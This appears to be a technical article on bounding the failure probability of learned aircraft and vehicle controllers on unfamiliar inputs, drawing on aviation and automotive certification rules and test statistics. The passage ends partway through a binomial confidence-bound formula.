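# Conservative failure-probability estimates for learned controllers on unfamiliar inputs

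## What is being estimated and why unfamiliar inputs matter

A learned controller is a control system that chooses actions using at least one part fitted to data instead of written as rules. That part may perceive the surroundings, or it may be the policy, the function that picks the next action. Learned controllers steer cars, drones and robots, and companies have begun to test them on aircraft. Where a mistake can kill, a regulator needs an estimate of how often the controller will fail. Tests provide one for conditions similar to those tested. An unfamiliar input, which the machine-learning literature calls out-of-distribution (OOD), is one unlike those the evidence covers. For such inputs, there are no test results to count, and the fitting did little to constrain the fitted part's output. A conservative failure-probability estimate is a number meant to be at or above the true failure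 probability even for these inputs, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions.

### A camera that finds the runway

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned controller that the Swiss company Daedalean built and flew in a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. One neural network finds the runway in the image, and a second estimates the runway's geometry from a crop around it. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, smooths the result over successive images, and reports how far the aircraft is from its glide path. A pilot or an autopilot follows that guidance to descend.

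Small errors in reading an image can cause large errors in the estimated aircraft position. In a related design, a network marks the corners of the runway, and a solver finds the aircraft position from which the real corners would appear at those pixels. From several kilometres out, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by up to hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

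Balduzzi and colleagues list five events that could count as a failure of a landing system: reporting a runway that is not there, missing one in plain view, losing track of it, detecting it too late, and giving wrong guidance. They rate the severity of wrong guidance by who is flying and whether anyone notices the error. If the system flags the error, the effect is minor, because the pilot or a higher-level system lands another way. If the system does not flag it but a pilot is watching in clear daylight, the effect is major. In an autonomous landing, an unflagged error is catastrophic, because the aircraft may fly into the ground while under full control.

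Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, turn this into a precise event. They fix an alert limit ℓ, the largest position error the operation can tolerate, and define the failure as

|estimated position − true position| > ℓ and ‖r‖ < τ.

Here r measures how badly the marked corners fit together, and τ is the threshold above which the software raises a flag. The event requires both that the guidance is dangerously wrong and that nothing has flagged it. The check works because four corners give eight pixel coordinates, two more than are needed to solve for the six unknowns of position and orientation. One misplaced corner usually spoils the fit. But if all the corners shift together in a way that matches some other aircraft position, the fit stays perfect and the estimate can be wrong by any amount. Bruvik and colleagues point out that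 the guaranteed error bound is infinite if there is no restriction on which faults can occur. Any useful bound therefore depends on an assumption about what can go wrong.

After a flag, a fallback takes over. This is a simpler action or controller, such as breaking off the approach. The fallback can also fail, so the definition of failure for the whole aircraft must include it. From here on, a failure is a landing with unflagged guidance beyond the alert limit, or one in which the fallback took over and ended in harm.

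### From a failure to a probability

A failure probability is the chance of a defined harmful outcome per stated unit. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) restates the usual convention that continuously running functions, such as collision avoidance, get a failure rate over time, while functions that act on demand get a probability per demand. Landing guidance fits the second form, with each landing counted as a demand. Aviation states its top-level targets per flight hour, so converting between the two requires knowing how many landings a typical flight hour contains.

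It may seem odd to speak of probability at all, since a trained network in a given state returns the same output every time it receives the same image. The chance lies in which images turn up. That is why a failure probability always refers to an operational profile, which states how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If a share w₁ of landings is of kind 1, with failure probability f₁, and so on for the other kinds, then

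P(failure) = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + …

The failure probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs, so it can change even when the network does not. Balduzzi and colleagues found gaps in their own data for runways wider than 50 metres and for desert surroundings. A failure probability measured on those data may be fine for a flying club in Florida but quite wrong for an operator in Arizona. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report of Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, states that performance guarantees for unseen data assume that the development data and the inputs met in service come from the same operating space, with the same probabilities.

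A best estimate and a conservative estimate from the same tests mean different things. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a network that looks for stop signs misses 148 signs in 100,000 test images. The best estimate of its miss probability is 0.00148, and the true value is about as likely to be above that as below. With 99.99% confidence, they can claim only that the probability is at most 0.002. The confidence level describes the procedure, meaning that if many teams repeated the test and computed the limit the same way, at least 99.99% of their limits would be at or above the true value. Cima and colleagues stress that people commonly misread such a figure as the probability that the true value lies within one particular limit.

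A failure probability of 1 is a valid upper bound for any machine, but it is useless because it is too high to permit operation. Bruvik and colleagues face a milder form of this problem. Their system counts as unavailable whenever its guaranteed error bound exceeds the alert limit, even on approaches where the guidance was good. The difficulty is finding a bound that is low enough to permit operation and rests on assumptions someone can defend.

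### Chance variation and missing knowledge

Some errors would remain no matter how much data anyone collected. Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image, which may not be enough information to tell it from the background. Researchers call this chance variation aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. A network trained without desert runways may do well or badly on them, and data from a few hundred desert approaches would greatly reduce that uncertainty.

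Balduzzi and colleagues estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. Each network predicts a spread around its own answer, which represents the aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between the networks represents the epistemic uncertainty. This assumes that the networks make different mistakes, which Balduzzi and colleagues say a complete assessment would have to study and justify.

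The distinction matters for the landing system because it smooths its estimates over many images. Smoothing removes most of the effect of isolated errors, but errors from missing knowledge tend to affect consecutive frames. If the network misjudges one frame of a desert runway, it will probably misjudge the next, taken a fraction of a second later. Suppose a dangerous landing takes k bad frames in a row and each frame is bad with probability q. Treating the frames as independent gives a probability of qᵏ, which is far too low if the frames go bad together. That is most likely to happen on unfamiliar inputs.

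### Three boundaries

People who say that an input is "outside what the system can handle" may mean any of three things.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) gives one for runway detection. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the light must be clear daylight without fog or rain, and the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with a descent path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and limits on roll, pitch and yaw. An engineer can check most of this with a position sensor, without looking at the image.

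The distribution of the training data describes how often each kind of input occurs in the source of the training examples. It need not match the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a public runway data set, against their approach cone. About 36% lay outside it, and they removed those images before training.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the model scope as the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct, {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f is the model and Ω gives the true answer. Retraining the network changes the scope, even if the data and the ODD stay the same. Nobody can list the model scope in advance, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image.

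An approach to a desert runway on a clear day shows how the three come apart. It satisfies every line of the ODD. If the training set contained no deserts, it lies outside the training distribution. Whether it lies inside the model scope depends on whether the network happens to place the corners correctly. Other combinations occur as well:

| Input | ODD | Training distribution | Model scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
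| Clear approach to a desert runway, no deserts in training, corners correct | inside | outside | inside |
| The same approach, corners wrong | inside | outside | outside |
| Clear approach much like the training images, one corner placed on a taxiway | inside | inside | outside |
| View from outside the approach cone, of a kind present in training, corners correct | outside | inside | inside |

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not catch all errors. It would accept the taxiway case, which Guérin and colleagues call an in-distribution error. It would also reject the desert approach even though the corners were correct, which would reduce availability without improving safety.

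Terminology varies across the literature. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, apply "out-of-distribution" to all three kinds of trouble. For example, a European car that reads traffic signs may meet a Chinese sign (outside the ODD), a sign too rare in the training images for the network to learn, or a sign the network failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for inputs inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. Valentin and colleagues use "out of model scope" when the network's internal features contain too little evidence of a runway, such as edges and threshold markings. Software can check for this condition in flight, but it is not the same as an error, since a network can register every edge and still misplace a corner.

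The edge of the training distribution also has no obvious location. Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images didn't plainly stop being familiar at any step, so an analyst has to choose a boundary and record it. For a failure estimate, the sensible boundary is around the inputs that the tests represent, because the measured failure rate applies to those inputs. The ODD is too broad if the tests left out parts of it. The model scope would be ideal, but how often inputs fall outside it is unknown.

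### The inequality

With that line drawn, every landing is either familiar or unfamiliar. A monitor, a component that watches inputs, internal signals or outputs, either flags it in time for the fallback to act or does not. That gives four cases, and five quantities to describe them:

- p bounds the probability that a familiar landing fails while the controller is in charge.
- a is the false-alarm rate, here the share of familiar landings that the monitor flags.
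- r bounds the probability that the fallback fails once it has taken over.
- u is the frequency of unfamiliar landings in the operational profile.
- m is the miss rate, here the share of unfamiliar landings that the monitor fails to flag.

If a landing is familiar and has no flag, the controller flies it. Among familiar landings, the probability of having no flag and failing is at most p. Familiar landings make up a share 1 − u of all landings, so this case adds at most (1 − u)·p to the overall probability of failure, which is no more than p.

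When a familiar landing is flagged, the fallback takes over, even though the controller might have landed safely. This happens on a share (1 − u)·a of all landings, and each fails with probability at most r, so these landings add at most a·r to the overall failure probability.

If the landing is unfamiliar and the monitor flags it, the fallback also takes over. This case makes up a share u·(1 − m) of landings, and its failure probability is again at most r, so it contributes at most u·r to the overall failure probability.

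The remaining case is an unfamiliar landing that the monitor misses, which makes up a share u·m of all landings. The controller stays in charge, with no evidence of how it performs on such an input. The derivation treats failure as certain, so this case contributes u·m·1 to the estimate.

The four cases do not overlap and nothing falls outside them, so their contributions add up:

P(failure) ≤ p + a·r + u·m + u·r = p + a·r + u·(m + r).

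The simplification only drops factors no greater than 1, such as 1 − u, so it can raise the bound but never lower it. The algebra doesn't assume that the cases are independent, but it does require each symbol to mean the same thing on both sides. All five must refer to landings, so a false-alarm rate per image must first be converted into how often a whole landing triggers at least one flag. The miss rate must hold for the unfamiliar landings that occur in service, which may differ from those tested in a laboratory. And r must cover the fallback in bad conditions as well as good ones. If fog blinds the camera and also makes the fallback less reliable, a value of r measured in sunshine is too low.

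The closest published bound is that of Kläs and colleagues. They split inputs by whether they fall inside the "target application scope", their name for the ODD, and assume that the test data represent the whole scope. They set the failure probability outside it to 1, arguing that there are infinitely many such inputs and no way to test them representatively. Unlike the inequality above, their bound adds nothing for the fallback. It omits flagged errors and leaves the rest of the system to handle them. Their correction for detected errors also contains a small mistake, because it subtracts the detected failures without scaling them by the share of inputs inside the scope. This makes the result too low by a product of three small numbers. The difference hardly matters in their example, but the mistake is a good reason to work case by case.

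Counting every missed unfamiliar input as a failure, with a factor of 1, is a decision about how to treat ignorance. A network is not expected to fail on every desert runway, and Guérin and colleagues show that classifiers get many altered images right. If g is the true failure probability on missed unfamiliar inputs, the term should be u·m·g, but no test has measured g. Certification tends to keep g at 1 and seek safety through the other quantities in the estimate. Learned uncertainty estimators try to replace that 1 with a smaller value, computed from the network's outputs or from disagreement within an ensemble. Cima and colleagues caution that an uncertainty a network learns to output seems meaningful only for inputs from the training distribution. Even for those inputs, it can be slightly too low. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing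 System* (2025) reports learned uncertainties that were well calibrated but slightly overconfident on ordinary runway images.

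## How aircraft and road vehicle certification treats what is unknown

Aviation authorities settled how to treat missing evidence decades before anyone proposed landing an aeroplane with a neural network. Road vehicle authorities addressed the question later and left more of the answer to manufacturers. Both assign the worst possible value only to particular unknowns, which often do not include the errors of a learned controller.

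### Severity and permitted probability

Large aeroplanes in Europe must meet CS-25.1309, a specification from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The matching American rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains one accepted way to comply. It accompanies the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which made the criteria uniform across systems such as flight controls and engines.

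Both agencies start from failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people, such as wrong guidance during a landing that nobody notices. Engineers judge how severe the effect would be, and the severity fixes how often it may occur:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
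| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The regulations use terms such as "extremely improbable". The numbers for these terms come from the guidance, and the FAA treats them as a supplement to engineering judgment. The FAA doesn't ask companies seeking approval to calculate anything for minor failure conditions.

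The one-in-a-billion figure comes from several round numbers. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They reasoned that all the systems on a new aeroplane together should cause less than one such accident per ten million flight hours. Later they assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. EASA acknowledges that the hundred was arbitrary.

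Suppose a type of aeroplane flies 300 million hours over the life of the fleet. A single failure condition at the limit would occur 0.3 times on average, which roughly fits the FAA's description of an event not anticipated during the life of the fleet. A hundred conditions at the limit would cause 30 accidents on average. The limit therefore keeps accidents rare only if most conditions stay well below it or there are far fewer than a hundred.

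The FAA doesn't let an applicant average a landing system's risk over hours of cruise. If a failure can occur only in one phase of flight, the limit applies per flight, and the applicant converts it to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, however long the flight lasts. On a five-hour flight, this allows a catastrophic failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per landing, whereas averaging would allow 5 × 10⁻⁹.

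These figures apply to large transport aeroplanes. Older FAA guidance for small aeroplanes allowed catastrophic failure conditions at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour in the lightest single-engine class. The permitted rate of catastrophic failure for the same runway camera could therefore be a thousand times higher in one of these aeroplanes than in an airliner.

### Failures that engineers must assume

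For a catastrophic failure condition, the FAA requires more than a low calculated probability. Engineers must also assume that any single component will fail on any given flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The only exception is a failure that any knowledgeable person would agree simply will not happen. Engineers may not use probabilities to justify this exception.

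A "single" failure can involve more than one part, because any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as one. Three copies of a runway network would all misread the same desert runway, and three different networks trained on the same images might too. An applicant who multiplied the three networks' error rates would be treating their errors as independent, when under the rule they may count as a single failure.

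EASA sets a further limit on latent failures, which happen without being noticed, as when a monitor stops working. If a latent failure plus one other failure would be catastrophic, the probability of the latent failure must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the other failure must stay below about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. In a worked example, one component fails latently at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has already failed reaches about 4 × 10⁻³. A second component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The probability of the combined failure is then 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the 10⁻⁹ target. EASA still rejects the design because the latent failure's probability of 4 × 10⁻³ is more than 1 in 1,000.

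The inequality in the previous section allows the trade that EASA rejects here. Its term u·m can be tiny because unfamiliar landings are rare, even if the monitor misses most of them. The limit on latent failures prevents this trade for broken equipment, but it doesn't clearly apply to a monitor that works as built and still misses an unfamiliar input. An engineer who wanted the same protection in that case would have to set a separate upper limit on m.

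The FAA sets such a ceiling for some protective systems. Although cargo fires are very rare, any single failure that disables fire detection or suppression in the hold must meet the standard for a major failure condition.

### Mistakes that get no probability

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by counting failures in service. A design mistake, however, is present in every copy from the first flight and causes trouble whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing used to find such mistakes in simple systems. In complex ones, engineers either cannot list all the possible states or cannot test them all.

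Both agencies therefore accept development assurance in place of a number. This is planned and documented work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The more severe the failure condition, the more rigorous the work must be. For software, developers follow DO-178C, an industry standard with levels from A, where an error could be catastrophic, down to E, where it could not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Meeting the objectives does not produce a failure rate, and DO-178C warns against treating a level as one.

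Aircraft safety calculations include hardware failures at their measured rates but usually include no rate for software mistakes, which is arithmetically the same as giving them a probability of zero. This is the most favorable assumption possible about design mistakes, despite aviation's reputation for assuming the worst, and certification relies on the quality of the engineering to justify it.

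The justification is reasonable for ordinary code, where a reviewer can trace each part of the program to a requirement and check it. A trained network has no separate part that handles desert runways. A reviewer can confirm that the software multiplies the network's weights correctly and still not know whether the network's output is right. Developers also measure the network's error rate and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. Development assurance aims to find and correct mistakes, so it is poorly suited to a component that is expected to make them. A learned controller therefore needs a failure probability, although conventional software does not.

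EASA lets engineers consider a system's architecture when they assign assurance levels, so a component may need less rigorous assurance if an independent one can compensate for its failures. Standards for runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted controller can take over from a complex one, build on the same idea.

### A probability of one when nobody has data

The clearest pessimistic rule in either field concerns conditions outside the aircraft, such as bad weather. A safety analysis often multiplies the probability of a component failure by the probability of such a condition. The FAA publishes probabilities that applicants may use without further argument, but for some conditions its tables list only "No accepted standard data". An applicant who wants to use a probability below 1 for one of those conditions "must provide a justified value".

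An applicant who cannot show how often an aeroplane meets air colder than −70 °C must analyse the system as if the air were always that cold. The same applies to icing worse than the aircraft's certified limits. EASA has no accepted figure for how often either condition occurs, nor for lightning strikes or engine fires. Applicants may propose one if valid statistics or service experience support it, and EASA wants to agree the figure early.

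Collecting data can greatly change the analysis. EASA's 2020 amendment gave no accepted figure for a cargo fire that starts without any aeroplane failure. Four years later, the FAA listed cargo fires at 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, based on research it had sponsored at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. That figure is 25 million times lower than a default probability of 1.

For six conditions, the FAA prints both an older accepted value and a figure from the Dutch centre's research, and the older value is higher every time. It is twice as high for strong headwinds during take-off and landing, and 2,500 times as high for flight conditions that require a stall warning. This is modest evidence that the assigned values erred on the safe side, although it covers only conditions that occur often enough to be counted.

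A related rule applies even when good data exist. For a condition that the designers built the aeroplane to handle, such as a landing in very poor visibility, both agencies say that the analysis should usually use a probability of 1. Applied to the runway camera, the rule would make a large difference. Suppose 1% of landings are at desert runways, where the guidance fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and it fails with probability 10⁻⁹ everywhere else. Weighted by the operational profile, the failure probability is

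0.01 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

Setting the probability of a desert landing to 1 raises the estimated failure probability by a factor of about ninety, to 10⁻⁶. But the higher figure also holds for an operator who flies only in Arizona, because it doesn't depend on the mix of runways.

Both rules concern how often a condition occurs, u in the inequality. Neither sets g, the probability that the controller fails once it meets the condition. Tests and physical analysis normally supply g for conventional equipment, but it is missing for a network given a kind of input that nobody tested.

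The FAA's general advice on uncertain data still applies. An applicant who cannot validate data or assumptions that the result depends on should either build extra conservatism into the analysis or design, or show that the conclusion holds across the whole range of uncertainty. Setting g to 1 follows this advice, though the FAA does not specifically require it. For a new kind of system, the applicant may later use service data to relax the extra conservatism.

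### Losing track of other aircraft

Cima and colleagues apply the severity classes to a learned system that uses a camera to detect other aircraft. They consider one version that advises a pilot and one for a fully autonomous aircraft. Their ratings for a complete loss of detection depend on whether the system reports the loss, whether there is a conflicting aircraft, and whether there is a pilot.

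| Loss of traffic detection | With a pilot | Fully autonomous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported, no conflicting aircraft | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, conflicting aircraft present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unreported, no conflicting aircraft | Major | Hazardous |
| Unreported, conflicting aircraft present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

With a pilot aboard, a reported loss has a single severity rating, because the crew can look out of the window. An unreported loss is rated one or two classes more severe, and removing the pilot adds another class. On the scale for large aeroplanes, the permitted probability falls from about 10⁻³ per flight hour for a reported loss with a pilot to 10⁻⁹ for an unreported loss without one, when another aircraft is on a collision course.

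An unreported loss of detection in an autonomous aircraft is hazardous even with no traffic nearby because, Cima and colleagues reason, the aircraft is then only one outside event away from a catastrophe. This limits how much credit an applicant can take for a low chance of traffic. Suppose the system loses detection without reporting it L times per flight hour, and a conflicting aircraft is present in a share q of those cases. The large-aeroplane scale requires L·q ≤ 10⁻⁹ for the catastrophic cases and, if we ignore the small share of losses that coincide with traffic, L ≤ 10⁻⁷ for the hazardous ones.

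If nobody can justify a value for q, it has to be set to 1, and L can be no more than 10⁻⁹. If good data put q at one in a thousand, the catastrophic row alone would allow an L of 10⁻⁶, but the hazardous row limits L to 10⁻⁷. The rarity of traffic can therefore loosen the requirement by a factor of 100 at most.

A wrong output can be as bad as no output. In the autonomous aircraft, a misleading detection is catastrophic because it might make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground.

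For the pilot column, Cima and colleagues assume that the crew will watch for traffic as carefully as they would without the system. This is optimistic for pilots who have flown for months with a device that usually spots other aircraft first. If the crew becomes less watchful, an unreported loss of the system's function with a pilot starts to resemble one without a pilot. The autonomous column is stricter, and its catastrophic case assumes no help from air traffic control and no avoiding action by the other aircraft.

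EASA's general requirement for such warnings is that, if a failure would be catastrophic without one, the combination of the failure and a missing warning must be extremely improbable. The product u·m has the same form, with an unfamiliar input in place of a broken part.

### What aviation authorities ask of machine learning

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of a concept paper, extends development assurance to data and training under the name "learning assurance". Applicants have to define an operational design domain for the learned component. They also have to address whether their data are complete and representative, and the risk of unintended behaviour.

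In the process Cima and colleagues describe, developers derive data requirements from the system's requirements, collect and label the data, and train candidate networks. They evaluate the chosen network on data held out of training. After moving it to the aircraft's computer, they check that it still performs as well. An independent check then establishes whether the data matched the requirements. In service, a monitor has to confirm that inputs still come from the distribution identified during development. EASA also expects applicants to quantify how much unfamiliar data the monitor fails to detect.

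Representative data help only with conditions that somebody listed. If the operational design domain includes terrain type, checking the data can show that deserts are missing. But if nobody thought of terrain, the data can pass every check and still contain no deserts. Representativeness therefore gives good evidence about p and, for the listed conditions, about u, but it can't show that the list is complete.

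EASA's guidance covers Level 1, where the system assists a person, and Level 2, where people and the system work as a team. It leaves Level 3, advanced automation, to a later document. The catastrophic ratings in the table above are for an aircraft with no pilot, so the guidance is least developed where the targets are strictest. EASA also cautions that the paper is not definitive, although the agency can use the material in individual certification projects.

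Binding rules are still to come. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, sets four tasks: a regulatory framework that responds to the EU AI Act, generic means of compliance, and two rounds of changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers the generic part. A second proposal is meant to add the requirements to the rules for each area.

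A joint group of the industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International was drafting the matching engineering standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, when EASA published the concept paper in 2024. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published the same year, distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and favours starting with low-stakes applications.

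### How car makers rate a hazard

The main functional safety standard for cars is ISO 26262, now in its 2018 edition. It deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard in three ways:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It runs from E0, so unusual as to be incredible, to E4, more than 10% of operating time.
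- Controllability describes whether the driver or others can avoid the harm. It runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, where fewer than 90% of people could do so.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, adding their digits gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

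Suppose a steering controller may swerve into oncoming traffic. The severity is S3, and the exposure is E4 because cars often drive on two-way roads. If at least 90% of drivers could correct the swerve, controllability is C2, and the three class numbers add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. In a car with no driver, engineers would normally choose C3, which raises the requirement to ASIL D. Removing the human also raises the requirement in the traffic detection table.

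Like an aviation assurance level, an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) mostly prescribes how carefully people must work. Its probability targets cover only random hardware failures, and the target for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For software mistakes, both fields require certain methods but assign no failure rate, so neither assigns one to the mistakes of a learned steering controller.

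When engineers are in reasonable doubt about a class, ISO 26262 has them choose the higher one. This is cautious, but less so than aviation's default probability of 1. An engineer who hesitates between E2 (less than 1% of operating time) and E3 (between 1% and 10%) picks E3 and need not go to E4. The doubt raises the rating by one class, whereas a lack of accepted data may raise an aircraft engineer's probability estimate by several orders of magnitude. A situation rated E0 needs no ASIL at all. Engineers must record a reason for that rating, but they can still dismiss a rare situation on their own judgment.

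### Scenarios nobody has listed

ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality, covers cases where every part works as designed but the system still errs, as when a perception network mistakes a white lorry for the sky. Under ISO 26262, such an error is not a malfunction. In ISO 21448's terms, harm results when a "functional insufficiency", such as a network's poor performance in low sun, combines with a "triggering condition", such as a particular glare.

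The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the vehicle's design or restricting its use. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation, varied test drives and long periods of driving on public roads, and can then deal with the ones they find. The manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours without dangerous behaviour.

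Developers try to show that unknown scenarios, taken together, cause acceptably little harm, rather than setting the probability of harm in each one to 1. If test drives are representative of real traffic, unfamiliar situations occur in them about as often as they will in service. The measured failure rate then already includes u·g, so developers don't have to estimate u and g separately. But rare scenarios contribute few or no events to any practical test, and the measured rate stops applying if the cars move to a new city.

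ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, the quality of its data, and the argument that the component is safe enough, but it does not set a general failure rate.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, goes furthest in requiring developers to examine what they do not know. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and lists many topics that the case must either address or justify leaving out. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, measurements that would show in service that a claim in the safety case is false. For example, a developer who claims that the detector misses few pedestrians must keep measuring how many it misses. UL 4600 does not set a passing score, so a developer can meet it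 with a high failure estimate if the argument for accepting that estimate is sound.

### Numbers in European and UN rules

Under European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data and careful human driving. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative value for bringing such vehicles to market, based on current accidents involving cars, buses and lorries. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these leave no unreasonable risk.

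Aviation's overall budget for accidents caused by aircraft systems is also 10⁻⁷ per hour, but that is a rate of serious accidents, each of which may kill hundreds of people, while the road figure is a rate of deaths. Engineers divide the aviation budget among individual failure conditions. The road figure applies to the automated driving system as a whole, and there is no standard way to divide it among perception, planning and braking. A developer who wants a target for one neural network therefore has to choose its share and defend that choice.

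UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets no numerical limit on the probability of failure. It requires that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. This is a demanding test in familiar situations, such as another car cutting in, but in unfamiliar ones it depends on what people consider foreseeable. A collision that nobody could reasonably have foreseen does not violate this requirement, even if it kills someone. UN experts have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and monitoring in service.

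### Who has to prove what

Aircraft and car makers both have to show that their products are safe, but the two fields differ in who decides what is safe enough. An aircraft maker must follow the authority's published severity scale and get the authority's agreement before using a new probability for a condition. If there are no data, the default probability is 1. A car maker sets its own acceptance criterion, decides which scenarios are foreseeable, and argues that the unknown remainder is small. In Europe, an approval authority reviews that argument before the vehicle is sold. In the United States, manufacturers generally certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and UL 4600 is voluntary.

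Aviation certification is less pessimistic than its reputation suggests. The FAA accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and even higher values in some cases. Engineers need not consider a single failure combined with weather that is extremely remote or outside the normal flight envelope. They also need not consider weather more severe than existing standards and precedent establish. These limits are sensible for hardware with a long service record, but the combination that matters for a learned controller may lie outside that precedent.

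The most generous assumptions in certification are about human action. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. The analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly if the warning is recognisable and the required response doesn't overload them. EASA takes the same position, and its older wording put the probability of a correct response at one. In the inequality, this assumption would remove the crew's errors from r, the failure probability of the fallback. This kind of assumption about pilots proved wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX.

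Under the same provision, the FAA wants applicants to verify that the sensors and logic that alert the crew are "sufficient to always detect the situations" in which the crew has to act, across causes, flight phases and environments. A monitor that misses even 0.1% of unfamiliar inputs can't meet that wording. An applicant who wants credit for a pilot taking over from a learned controller must either find a monitor that never misses or persuade the FAA to accept a measured miss rate.

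## Bounding the failure rate on familiar inputs from tests

An analyst can use tests to estimate p, the inequality's term for the failure rate on familiar landings, but may need a great many of them. A controller that meets aviation's limits would fail so rarely that an affordable test programme will probably produce no failures. The analyst then has to decide how strongly that result supports a low value of p.

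### A record with no failures

Suppose a controller completes n trials, which may be landings, hours or miles, without failing. Assume that every trial has the same failure probability p, that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect another, and that test conditions occur as often as they will in service. The probability of getting through all n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would take a lot of luck. At 95% confidence, the analyst rejects every value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

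(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996, so for large n the bound is very close to 3/n. After 300 clean landings, the exact bound is 0.00994 and the shortcut gives 0.01. The shortcut is always slightly too high, which is the safe direction. Higher confidence requires more trials for the same bound, because the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

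Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. The entire fleet of the aeroplane type in the previous section's example flew 300 million hours over its life, a tenth of what the test requires. Older FAA guidance allowed the lightest aeroplanes a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which the same thousand aircraft could demonstrate in 125 days.

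If k of the n trials fail, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur just 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

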